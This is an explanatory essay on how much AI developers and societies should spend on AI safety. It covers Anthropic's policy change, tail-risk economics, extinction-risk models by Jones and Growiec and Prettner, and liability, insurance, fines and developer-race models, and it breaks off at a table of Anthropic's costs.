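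Anthropic made such a change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 removed that pledge for when Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, describes the change as abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, in a list of complaints reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

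Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals gain customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. The company made a similar point later in the year, saying "you can't do safety from second place", a remark also on Calvin's list.

The argument can be right. If the example firm had cut its chance of an incident to 0.1% a year and then closed, and all its customers moved to a rival with a 2% chance, the danger to outsiders would rise. But this depends on whether customers would move, whether the rival is less careful, and whether a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. If they all act on it, none of them pauses, and they drop their limits when keeping them would be costly and would matter.

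Since the revision, Anthropic has still taken precautions that its policy did not clearly require. It delayed the first stage of training by six weeks, for example, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has defended the company's record by listing other choices that cost it money, including a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. But outsiders cannot plan around a precaution that depends on what the company's leaders think at the time.

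Better evidence can justify moving a limit in either direction, as HSE accepts when it calls for regular reviews of its own standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. Readers can therefore check whether a goal became easier, although publishing the wording does not prevent the company from making goals easier.

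Companies could remove much of the pressure by all accepting the same limit. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common capability thresholds. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing one. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind careless ones. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not say who would enforce the limits. In Britain an operator that finds a safety limit too expensive cannot rewrite it, and has to persuade HSE or a court that the next precaution is grossly disproportionate.

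## Catastrophes with no loss record

A company has to estimate how likely the worst accident is, whether it weighs costs against benefits or keeps to a fixed limit. If that accident has never happened, the company cannot count past cases as it would for stolen laptops. For some kinds of loss, even a long record of smaller accidents gives a badly wrong estimate. Climate economists have argued about this problem for years, and other economists now apply similar tools to AI.

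### Why past losses mislead

Losses are heavy-tailed (or fat-tailed) when very large ones are rare but still common enough to strongly affect the average. Suppose for some company a loss ten times as large is only five times as rare.

| Size of loss | Chance each year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 1 in 10 | $1m |
| $100m | 1 in 50 | $2m |
| $1bn | 1 in 250 | $4m |
| $10bn | 1 in 1,250 | $8m |
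| $100bn | 1 in 6,250 | $16m |

The expected loss is $31m a year, and losses of $1bn or more make up 90% of it. Yet the company has about a 90% chance of going 20 years without a loss that large. It would probably avoid a $100m loss over those years too, and its accounts would then show average losses of around $1m a year, about a thirtieth of the expected loss.

The total also depends on where the table stops. Another row, for a $1tn loss with a chance of 1 in 31,250, would add $32m and more than double the expected loss. If a loss ten times as large were instead 20 times as rare, each row would add half as much as the one before, and the total would never pass $2m.

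Many familiar quantities, such as people's heights, roughly follow a bell curve, on which extreme values almost never occur. Only 0.13% of results on such a curve lie more than three standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the average (Conte and Kelly, 2021). Earthquakes do not follow this pattern. The one that struck Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than any previously measured there, which Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* compares to meeting a woman 20 feet tall. Harm from climate change may not follow it either. According to Quiggin's *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), half or more of the expected harm comes from outcomes that the UN's climate panel calls "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less.

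A clean record is weak evidence of safety when incidents are rare. Suppose the example firm's staff think the yearly chance of an incident is either 0.5% or 8%, and consider the two equally likely, so their average estimate is 4.25%. After five years without an incident, the probability they give the 8% figure falls only from 50% to 40%, and their average estimate falls to 3.5%. A firm relying on its record alone would need about 300 clean years to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%.

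### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of ignorance can overwhelm a cost-benefit calculation. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. People don't know how much they will be able to consume in the future or how widely the possible outcomes spread around the average, and they have to estimate that spread from a limited number of observations.

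Not knowing the spread of outcomes makes extreme ones much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. If the spread is known, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance is about 1 in 3,700 by a standard calculation. More data would lower that chance, but most observations fall in the middle of the range and provide little information about the extremes.

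Weitzman then asks how much people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future. The extra unit is worth more the poorer they turn out to be. Worse outcomes are less likely, but the value of the extra unit rises faster than their probability falls. Its average value across all possible outcomes is therefore infinite, however many observations people have, a result known as the dismal theorem.

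Nobody can spend an infinite amount, so Weitzman makes the amount finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die. He derives the floor from something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The amount to spend still grows without limit as the value rises, and Weitzman hopes at best to know the value to within a factor of ten.

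William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he points out that Weitzman's starting formula implies society should spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept some tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half were fairly common, at 1.1% of the records, but larger ones became rare quickly enough to keep the average finite at normal levels of risk aversion.

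That record is only partly reassuring. A country whose economy collapsed could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which would not be possible in a worldwide collapse.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied to an earlier version of these objections that Nordhaus used the same type of welfare formula in his own climate model. If that formula gives absurd results at the extremes, Nordhaus's conclusions also depend on an arbitrary choice. Climate economists had also estimated the harm from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming. Many curves fit the mild cases equally well but give very different estimates for the extreme ones.

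Nordhaus's argument about infinity is stronger than Weitzman's, but Weitzman's worry still applies to a finite answer that depends on a guess. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, which he illustrates with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They can use the distance if it settles, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the calculation has no stable answer. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis is safe.

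His most useful point for budgeting is that the theorem does not include policy, so it does not account for whether spending would reduce the risk. If no amount of money could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the asteroid budget, however terrible an impact would be.

### Jones's calculation for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies ordinary economics to the chance that AI kills everyone. If a statistical life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 of annual US output per person. People could spread the cost over time because they would be protecting decades of remaining life. If the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively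 the spending reduces the risk.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a risk of death of roughly 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. He accepts that the comparison is limited, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Some of the lost output also came from disruption that nobody chose.

In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The catastrophe either happens at the end of the period or never happens. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies:

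s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, and Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He sets the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10m divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

A fuller version allows for the falling returns to spending. In the main case, the period lasts ten years and money can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part:

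remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
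| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5m | 8.3% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% |

The other rows count only the lives of people alive today. For the last row, Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population. He values each of those lives twice as much as the remaining life of a 40-year-old today, because it would be a whole life. This triples the value at stake and nearly doubles the budget, although it counts only a small part of the possible future.

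Jones ran 10 million simulations to allow for uncertainty about several inputs at once. He drew the starting risk from between 0% and 2% and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations gave a best budget of zero. Among the rest, the average was about 12%. When he included future people, the overall average rose to 18.4%, and 15% still gave zero.

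### The option of not building

Jones assumes that people will develop AI whatever the danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who acts for everyone and can refuse to build it. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions. Growth rises from 1.75% a year to somewhere between 5% and 40% if the AI's goals match human interests, but everyone dies immediately if they don't.

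The risk that the planner accepts depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 30% a year and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the results are:

| Risk aversion | Largest risk of extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

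Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. At those values, welfare has an upper limit however much wealth grows, so faster growth cannot make up for much risk of death.

The very low figures also depend on how far present consumption is assumed to exceed the level at which people can barely survive. The published results imply a ratio of about 47,000. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts welfare within half a per cent of its ceiling before AI adds anything, so even limitless wealth would justify only a tiny risk. With a ratio of 50, the same formula would raise the accepted risk from 0.28% to about 9%.

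Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner with low risk aversion would still pay a great deal to reduce the danger. Their case for spending on safety therefore depends less on risk aversion than their case for refusing to build AI.

### The inputs nobody has measured

The 1% risk in Jones's main case is a judgment. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His figure is lower, but researchers have no track record of predicting human extinction against which to check any of these estimates. If the risk were 0.1%, the best budget in his model would be zero.

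The effect of spending is just as uncertain. Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so Jones has to assume how much of the removable risk that would remove. The budget is 15.8% of GDP if it removes half, 7.2% if it removes a fifth, and zero if it removes only a tenth. The average of 8.1% therefore depends as much on the ranges Jones chose for his simulations as on what is known about AI.

A reader made the same objection when discussing *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post whose title means spending is over a thousand times too low. The reader asked how much risk each dollar would remove, and was alarmed by the idea of an institution spending $100bn a year, because many people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's formula allows for extra money being wasted, but not for it increasing the risk.

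There may also be too few people and ideas to use the money well. One per cent of American GDP is about $290bn, enough to employ 580,000 people at $500,000 each. A sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise salaries or pay for weak projects until universities and companies had trained more researchers. Jones's model includes diminishing returns to total spending, but it does not limit how quickly society can increase spending and still use the money well.

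These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general case for spending. If the risk is near 1% and money can remove a fair part of it, even people who care only about themselves should want society to spend a lot.

### Why a company cannot copy the percentage

In Jones's model, the people who pay for safety are also those whose lives it protects. A company's owners receive only a small part of that benefit. If the example firm is worth $300bn, a 1% chance of losing all of it costs its owners an expected $3bn. A 1% chance of death for each of 340 million Americans, valued at $100,000 per person, comes to $34tn, more than 11,000 times as much.

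If the firm spent 15.8% of its revenue, or $3.2bn a year, it would just be using another benchmark ratio. Jones calculated the percentage from people's incomes and the value of their lives, and neither has any fixed relation to one company's sales. The firm also controls only part of the risk. If five developers each contributed a fifth of the 1% risk, one that made its own models perfectly safe would lower the total to 0.8%.

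A government could use the calculation to choose a national total, but would still have to decide how to divide the cost among developers, taxpayers and others. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Choosing a budget without one probability

A company that cannot agree on the probability of an incident can still work out how high it would have to be to justify a precaution. The example firm's $30m evaluations would cut the chance of an incident by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. If the evaluations cut any starting chance by a quarter, they would pay for themselves whenever that chance was above 0.24%, because a quarter of 0.24% of the $50bn loss is $30m. Directors who disagree about whether the chance is 0.5% or 8% can therefore agree to buy the evaluations,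 but they still need to know the size of the loss and how well the evaluations work.

Minimax regret is a decision rule for a firm that can list the possibilities but cannot say how likely each one is. Regret is how much more a decision costs than the best decision the firm could have made had it known the truth. The firm calculates the regret of every budget under each possibility and picks the budget whose largest regret is smallest.

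Suppose the starting chance could be 0.5%, 2% or 8%. The table uses the earlier Gordon–Loeb formula to show, for each budget, the amount the firm spends plus the remaining expected loss to everyone.

| Yearly budget | Total cost if the chance is 0.5% | If it is 2% | If it is 8% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $90m | $240m | $840m | $450m |
| $90m | $115m | $190m | $490m | $100m |
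| $115m | $135m | $195m | $435m | $45m |
| $190m | $203m | $240m | $390m | $113m |

The rule selects $115m. A more cautious firm might look only at the worst case and spend $190m, which has the lowest cost if the chance is 8%.

Minimax regret exposes the firm to a different kind of error. If one employee persuades the others to add a starting chance of 20% to the list, the budget rises to $173m, even if everyone else thinks 20% is absurd. An employee who wants a smaller budget can argue for leaving out the 8%. The firm therefore needs a fair way to decide which cases belong on the list, which requires some of the judgment about probability that the rule was supposed to avoid.

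Scenario stress tests don't need probabilities either. Bank regulators use them to check whether a bank could survive events such as a deep recession combined with a fall in house prices. The example firm might imagine that criminals have stolen a model and are using it to attack hospitals. Its staff would work out how long they would take to notice, who could shut down the affected systems on a Sunday night, and whether the firm could pay $1bn in claims. If a rehearsal showed that a shutdown took nine hours and the directors had set a limit of one hour, the budget would be the cost of reducing the shutdown time to that limit.

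For this to work, the firm needs detailed scenarios, a standard for passing, and staff time for realistic rehearsals. It also needs someone independent to choose the scenarios, because managers who must pay for the repairs will prefer disasters the firm can already handle. Even well-chosen scenarios don't show whether to spend the next $10m addressing model theft or some other danger, because the test does not compare how likely they are.

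## How liability, fines and insurance turn outside harm into a company's cost

The example firm's $115m budget under minimax regret was based on harm to everyone, although outsiders would bear 98% of it. The firm has no financial reason to count harm to outsiders unless someone makes it pay for that harm. Courts can do this through liability, regulators through fines, and insurers through premiums. Governments can also require the precautions directly.

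### How far private spending falls short

In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, working with Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended their model to include the losses that a breach causes to outsiders. They found that the best budget for society exceeds the best budget for the company by at most 37% of the expected external loss. For the example firm, that limit is about $360m a year (37% of $980m). The earlier spending formula gives a gap of $86m, because the best budget is $4.1m for the company and $90m for society.

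*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) calls the result of such externalities "rational underinvestment", which better training in risk analysis would not correct.

The gap between a company's best safety budget and the one society would want depends on how much of the outside harm the company has to pay for. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate that share for cyberattacks. If the example firm had to pay a tenth of outsiders' losses, its best budget would rise from $4.1m to $24m. If it had to pay half, its budget would be $61m, about two-thirds of what society would want. Even a partial charge reduces risk considerably, because the first dollars of safety spending remove the most risk.

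### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If courts could make the example firm pay outsiders the full $49bn, it would choose the $90m budget on its own. Nobody in government would need to know the firm's costs or which precautions worked best.

A firm cannot lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, because they cannot pay the other $70,000. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

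If the example firm could pay at most $10bn before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be 2% of $10bn, or $200m, and its best budget would be (√20 − 1) × $10m, or about $35m. The chance of an incident would fall to 0.45% a year instead of 0.2%, leaving 13 expected deaths a year instead of six. The firm would also have no reason to pay for measures that make an incident less severe unless they brought the damage below $10bn. For example, a shutdown system that cut the loss from $50bn to $20bn would save outsiders $30bn, but the firm would still lose $10bn.

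Shavell found that a negligence rule can sometimes do better. Under this rule, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, so meeting the standard removes the whole liability at once. Suppose courts treat the $90m budget as reasonable care. Complying would cost the example firm $92m a year, including $2m of its own expected losses. If the firm could pay at most $10bn, it would still choose negligence, because spending $35m and risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of only $79m. If it could pay a little over $13bn, complying would be cheaper and its budget would jump to $90m. Under strict liability, the same firm would spend only $41m.

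For negligence liability to work, the courts have to know what reasonable care is. If they thought $20m was enough, the firm would spend $20m. In AI cases, an injured person would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and under current American law "don't build the system" doesn't count as one.

An AI developer's ability to pay for harm depends partly on its size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20bn claim. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors, who might have put in more money or tried to leave.

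Both companies have grown a lot since then. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2bn a year, and the company took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 alone. OpenAI was worth $300bn in March 2025, and in September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4tn. A $20bn claim now looks much less likely to ruin either company. A claim as large as the example firm's $49bn might still do so, and a valuation is a poor guide to what a company could pay just after its product had killed 3,000 people.

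Governments could require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take on a risky activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. In an earlier paper, he gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost millions of dollars but whose expected loss is $100,000. A $2m asset requirement would exclude an owner with fewer assets, even one willing to pay the $100,000. Making parent companies or shareholders liable avoids this problem, provided they have money and some control over what the company does.

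### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should charge AI developers in advance for the risk of disasters whose damages they could not pay. A developer whose system caused a smaller harm would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the risk of a related catastrophe.

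The example firm could not pay $40bn of the $50bn loss. At a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, that unpaid share is an expected loss of $800m a year. Suppose the same faults cause near misses ten times as often as catastrophes, so the yearly chance of a near miss is 20%. A court could recover the expected $800m by charging the firm $4bn for each near miss. If precautions reduced near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, the firm would again take the full $50bn into account and would spend $90m on precautions.

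If near misses were only three times as common as catastrophes, each charge would have to be $13.3bn, more than the firm could pay. If a catastrophe came without warning, there would be no near miss to charge for. Weil concedes that his proposal works badly for such risks. He also accepts that a developer might learn to prevent the near misses while doing little about the catastrophe, so he would tie the damages to harms whose prevention also reduces the larger risk.

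American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislation is more likely than court rulings to change this. A statute could also set the rule in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also expects juries' estimates of the link between a small harm and a catastrophe to vary wildly. A developer facing an unpredictable penalty might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety staff. This seems right for early cases, when a jury would have almost no data on how often near misses turn into disasters.

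Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, with the government acting as insurer of last resort. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a survey that rewards honest answers, and the government could exclude a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. For the example firm, a fee covering the $40bn it could not pay would start at $800m a year and fall to $80m if the firm cut the chance of an incident to 0.2%. American nuclear operators once paid indemnity fees that depended only on a plant's maximum power, so the fees gave them no reason to run it more safely.

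State-backed compensation can leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits, an objection that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) discusses. Trout's fee would answer this objection only if the experts estimated the risk roughly correctly. The same paper considers a layered system like the one for nuclear power, in which private insurers pay first, national funds pay next, and cooperating governments guarantee the rest.

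Weil and his critics also disagree about how much of AI policy should rest on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say. He made the same case again in a February 2026 talk at Harvard College (2026), where the programme also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

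### What the largest fine would change

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. For the example firm, 3% of turnover is $600m.

If the firm were certain to receive the maximum fine after every incident, its loss would rise from $1bn to $1.6bn, and its best budget from $4.1m to only about $7.9m. The fine would have to be $49bn, about 80 times the legal maximum, to lead the firm to spend $90m. A real regulator would probably impose less than the maximum in many cases, or lose some appeals.

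Turnover is an odd basis for making a company pay for the harm it causes, because a small developer can cause a large disaster and its fine might be no more than €15m. The ceiling makes more sense as a limit on punishment for breaking a rule, which is how the Act uses it. The Commission can fine a developer for neglecting its duties or withholding documents even if nobody has been hurt.

### Premiums, limits and exclusions

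An insurer charges a premium that covers its expected payments plus a margin for costs, profit and the chance that it has misjudged the risk. For $50m of cover against the example firm's incident, the expected payment is 2% of $50m, or $1m a year. With a 30% margin, the premium is $1.3m. If the firm spent $90m to cut the chance of an incident to 0.2%, and the insurer lowered the premium in proportion, the firm would save about $1.2m a year, which is far too little to affect its decision on whether to spend the $90m.

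Actual cover for AI is about this small. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists limits of $25m from Armilla and $50m from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), two specialists in AI cover. Trout estimates that no company in any industry can buy more than about $20bn of commercial cover, even by combining several large policies.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats, from invented answers to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position for 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these, excluded it in 20%, and were unclear in the rest. The 53% is an upper limit because the figures come mostly from marketing material and public filings, while a customer's claim would depend on the wording of the actual policy.

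Insurers are adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Trout, even policies that don't mention AI will almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which make up much of what people fear from advanced AI.

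Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many of their customers use the same few models. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with $10m of cover and a 1% yearly chance of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, or $100m, and will almost never see more than 20. If every claim comes from a fault in one shared model, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $10bn. The average yearly payout is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10bn loss. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this kind of accumulated loss.

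Insurers also have little experience to set prices from. None of the AI products in the study has a published record of how claims developed. A companion paper compared the products with 3,054 public AI incidents. It found no cases of model drift, the gradual decline of a model as conditions change, although seven products were described as covering it. Only three were described as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

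### Whether insurance makes a developer more careful

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough insurance. If the example firm insured the whole $50bn loss, four-fifths of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. In Shavell's model, a company that doesn't mind risk for its own sake buys no cover. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory. Weil favours compulsory insurance because a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it before training or releasing a model, which would restrain leaders who underrate the risk.

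Compulsory insurance can raise or lower spending on safety. If the insurer can see what the company does and adjusts the premium to match, every precaution lowers the premium. If the insurer can't see what the company does, the company pays the same premium however careless it is. The table applies this to the example firm, leaving out insurers' margins.

| Arrangement | Loss that depends on the firm's precautions | Best yearly budget |
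|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1bn | $4.1m |
| Maximum EU fine after every incident | $1.6bn | $7.9m |
| Strict liability, with $10bn available to pay | $10bn | $35m |
| The same, plus $20bn of cover at a premium that follows the risk | $30bn | $67m |
| Cover for all outside harm at a fixed premium | $1bn | $4.1m |
| Everyone's losses | $50bn | $90m |

In the fifth row, the victims receive full compensation, but the firm is no more careful than it would be without liability. An AI insurer would probably fall somewhere between the fourth and fifth rows. It can check that a developer has installed a monitoring system or run a set of evaluations, but it will find it harder to tell whether the staff who ran the evaluations were trying to find problems. Shavell similarly distinguishes a nuclear operator's equipment, which an insurer can inspect, from the quality of its training.

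Trout gives examples of insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research, and of others that charged too little to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit outsiders, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. He prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally owned by the large developers, with compulsory cover for catastrophes only. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

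*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as the precedent for AI, because governments combined clear liability for nuclear power with compulsory insurance. The comparison is useful for large and uncertain risks, but an insurer of power stations can work with a design that stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its model several times a year.

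### Rules that require the spending itself

A rule that requires precautions applies regardless of what the company could pay after a disaster. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes this approach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

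The code sets no minimum amount, so what it requires largely depends on the meaning of "appropriate". The example firm could call $4.1m appropriate, and an official who disagreed would need a way to calculate a better figure. A fixed share of revenue would be easier to enforce but would have all the faults of a benchmark ratio.

Fines work much better when they punish a failure to take precautions than when they follow an incident. Raising the safety budget from $4.1m to $90m increases the example firm's own costs by about $74m a year, after allowing for the losses it avoids. A $600m fine for failing to do this would make complying cheaper as long as the chance of being fined was above about 12% a year. The same fine after an incident would raise the budget by less than $4m, because an incident might not happen for decades, whereas an inspector can find a missing precaution in any year.

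Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement for AI developers. An audit raises the chance that someone discovers a missing precaution, although it does not by itself reduce the chance of an incident. That chance of discovery has to exceed 12%. The value of an audit therefore depends on the auditor's standard, because an auditor who only checks whether a developer kept its own promises will pass a developer that promised very little.

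Shavell points out two limits of direct regulation. It works only as well as the regulator understands which precautions are worthwhile, and AI regulators understand this less well than developers do. A company that follows every rule also pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still release more dangerous products than it would if it had to cover the expected harm.

### Developers in a race

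So far the example firm has had no competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between several developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

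A developer can lose money by improving safety even when the improvement benefits developers as a group. In an invented example, two equal developers compete for a $10bn prize, which the winner receives only if a disaster is avoided. The chance of avoiding one is 90%, so each developer expects $4.5bn before counting any loss from a disaster. One then moves some computing power to safety, which lowers its performance by a tenth and raises the chance of avoiding a disaster to 92%. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.4%, and its expected prize falls by $142m. Its rival's expected prize rises by $342m, for a combined gain of $200m.

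A developer would accept the $142m loss if a disaster cost it more than about $7.1bn, because cutting the chance of a disaster by two percentage points would then save it at least that much. Strict liability would be enough to persuade a firm that could pay $10bn, but the maximum EU fine plus $1bn of its own losses would not. If a rule made both developers move the same amount of computing power, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rose to 94%, each would expect $4.7bn. That is more than either would expect without the rule, which is a strong argument for binding them together.

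Liability does not cover some of the harm from a race between developers. When one developer's progress pushes others to hurry and take less care, courts cannot sensibly hold that developer responsible for what the others do, as Weil notes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI.

Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens when computing power becomes more expensive, as it would under the chip tax that Jones raised. They use two formulas:

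performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. A tax on computing power leads developers to buy less of it, which improves safety in the first case and worsens it in the second. For identical developers, the tax's effect on safety changes direction at θ = α/β.

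A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may only intensify the race. When safety is much harder to achieve at high performance, subsidising the more productive developer is usually better than subsidising its rival, though giving no subsidy can be better still.

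Subsidising the more careful developer can also backfire. If that developer is careful because it would lose more from a disaster, the subsidy can lead its rival to cut corners to keep up. A liability law that reached only some developers would create this difference in losses, so a government that also subsidised the developers it could sue might make a disaster more likely. A subsidy helps when the developer is careful because it thinks safety is very hard to achieve, its rival is far more complacent, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

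The model has one round of decisions, no developer can enter or leave, and everyone knows everyone else's abilities. The prize is fixed, so a developer gains nothing from better performance except a higher chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues could not prove their results algebraically, so they checked them by computer for many chosen values. They give no estimate of θ for real AI systems, and without one a government cannot tell whether a tax on chips would make developers safer or more reckless.

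## What AI developers spend on safety and how they set it

The developers in Jensen and colleagues' race model divide their computing power between performance and safety. Real developers make the same choice but publish little about it. In October 2026, Anthropic published its accounts before selling shares to the public, giving the clearest view so far of a leading developer's costs, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

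### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists three main costs, and safety is not one of them. Cost of revenue is what Anthropic spends on running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly computing power for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude.

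| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
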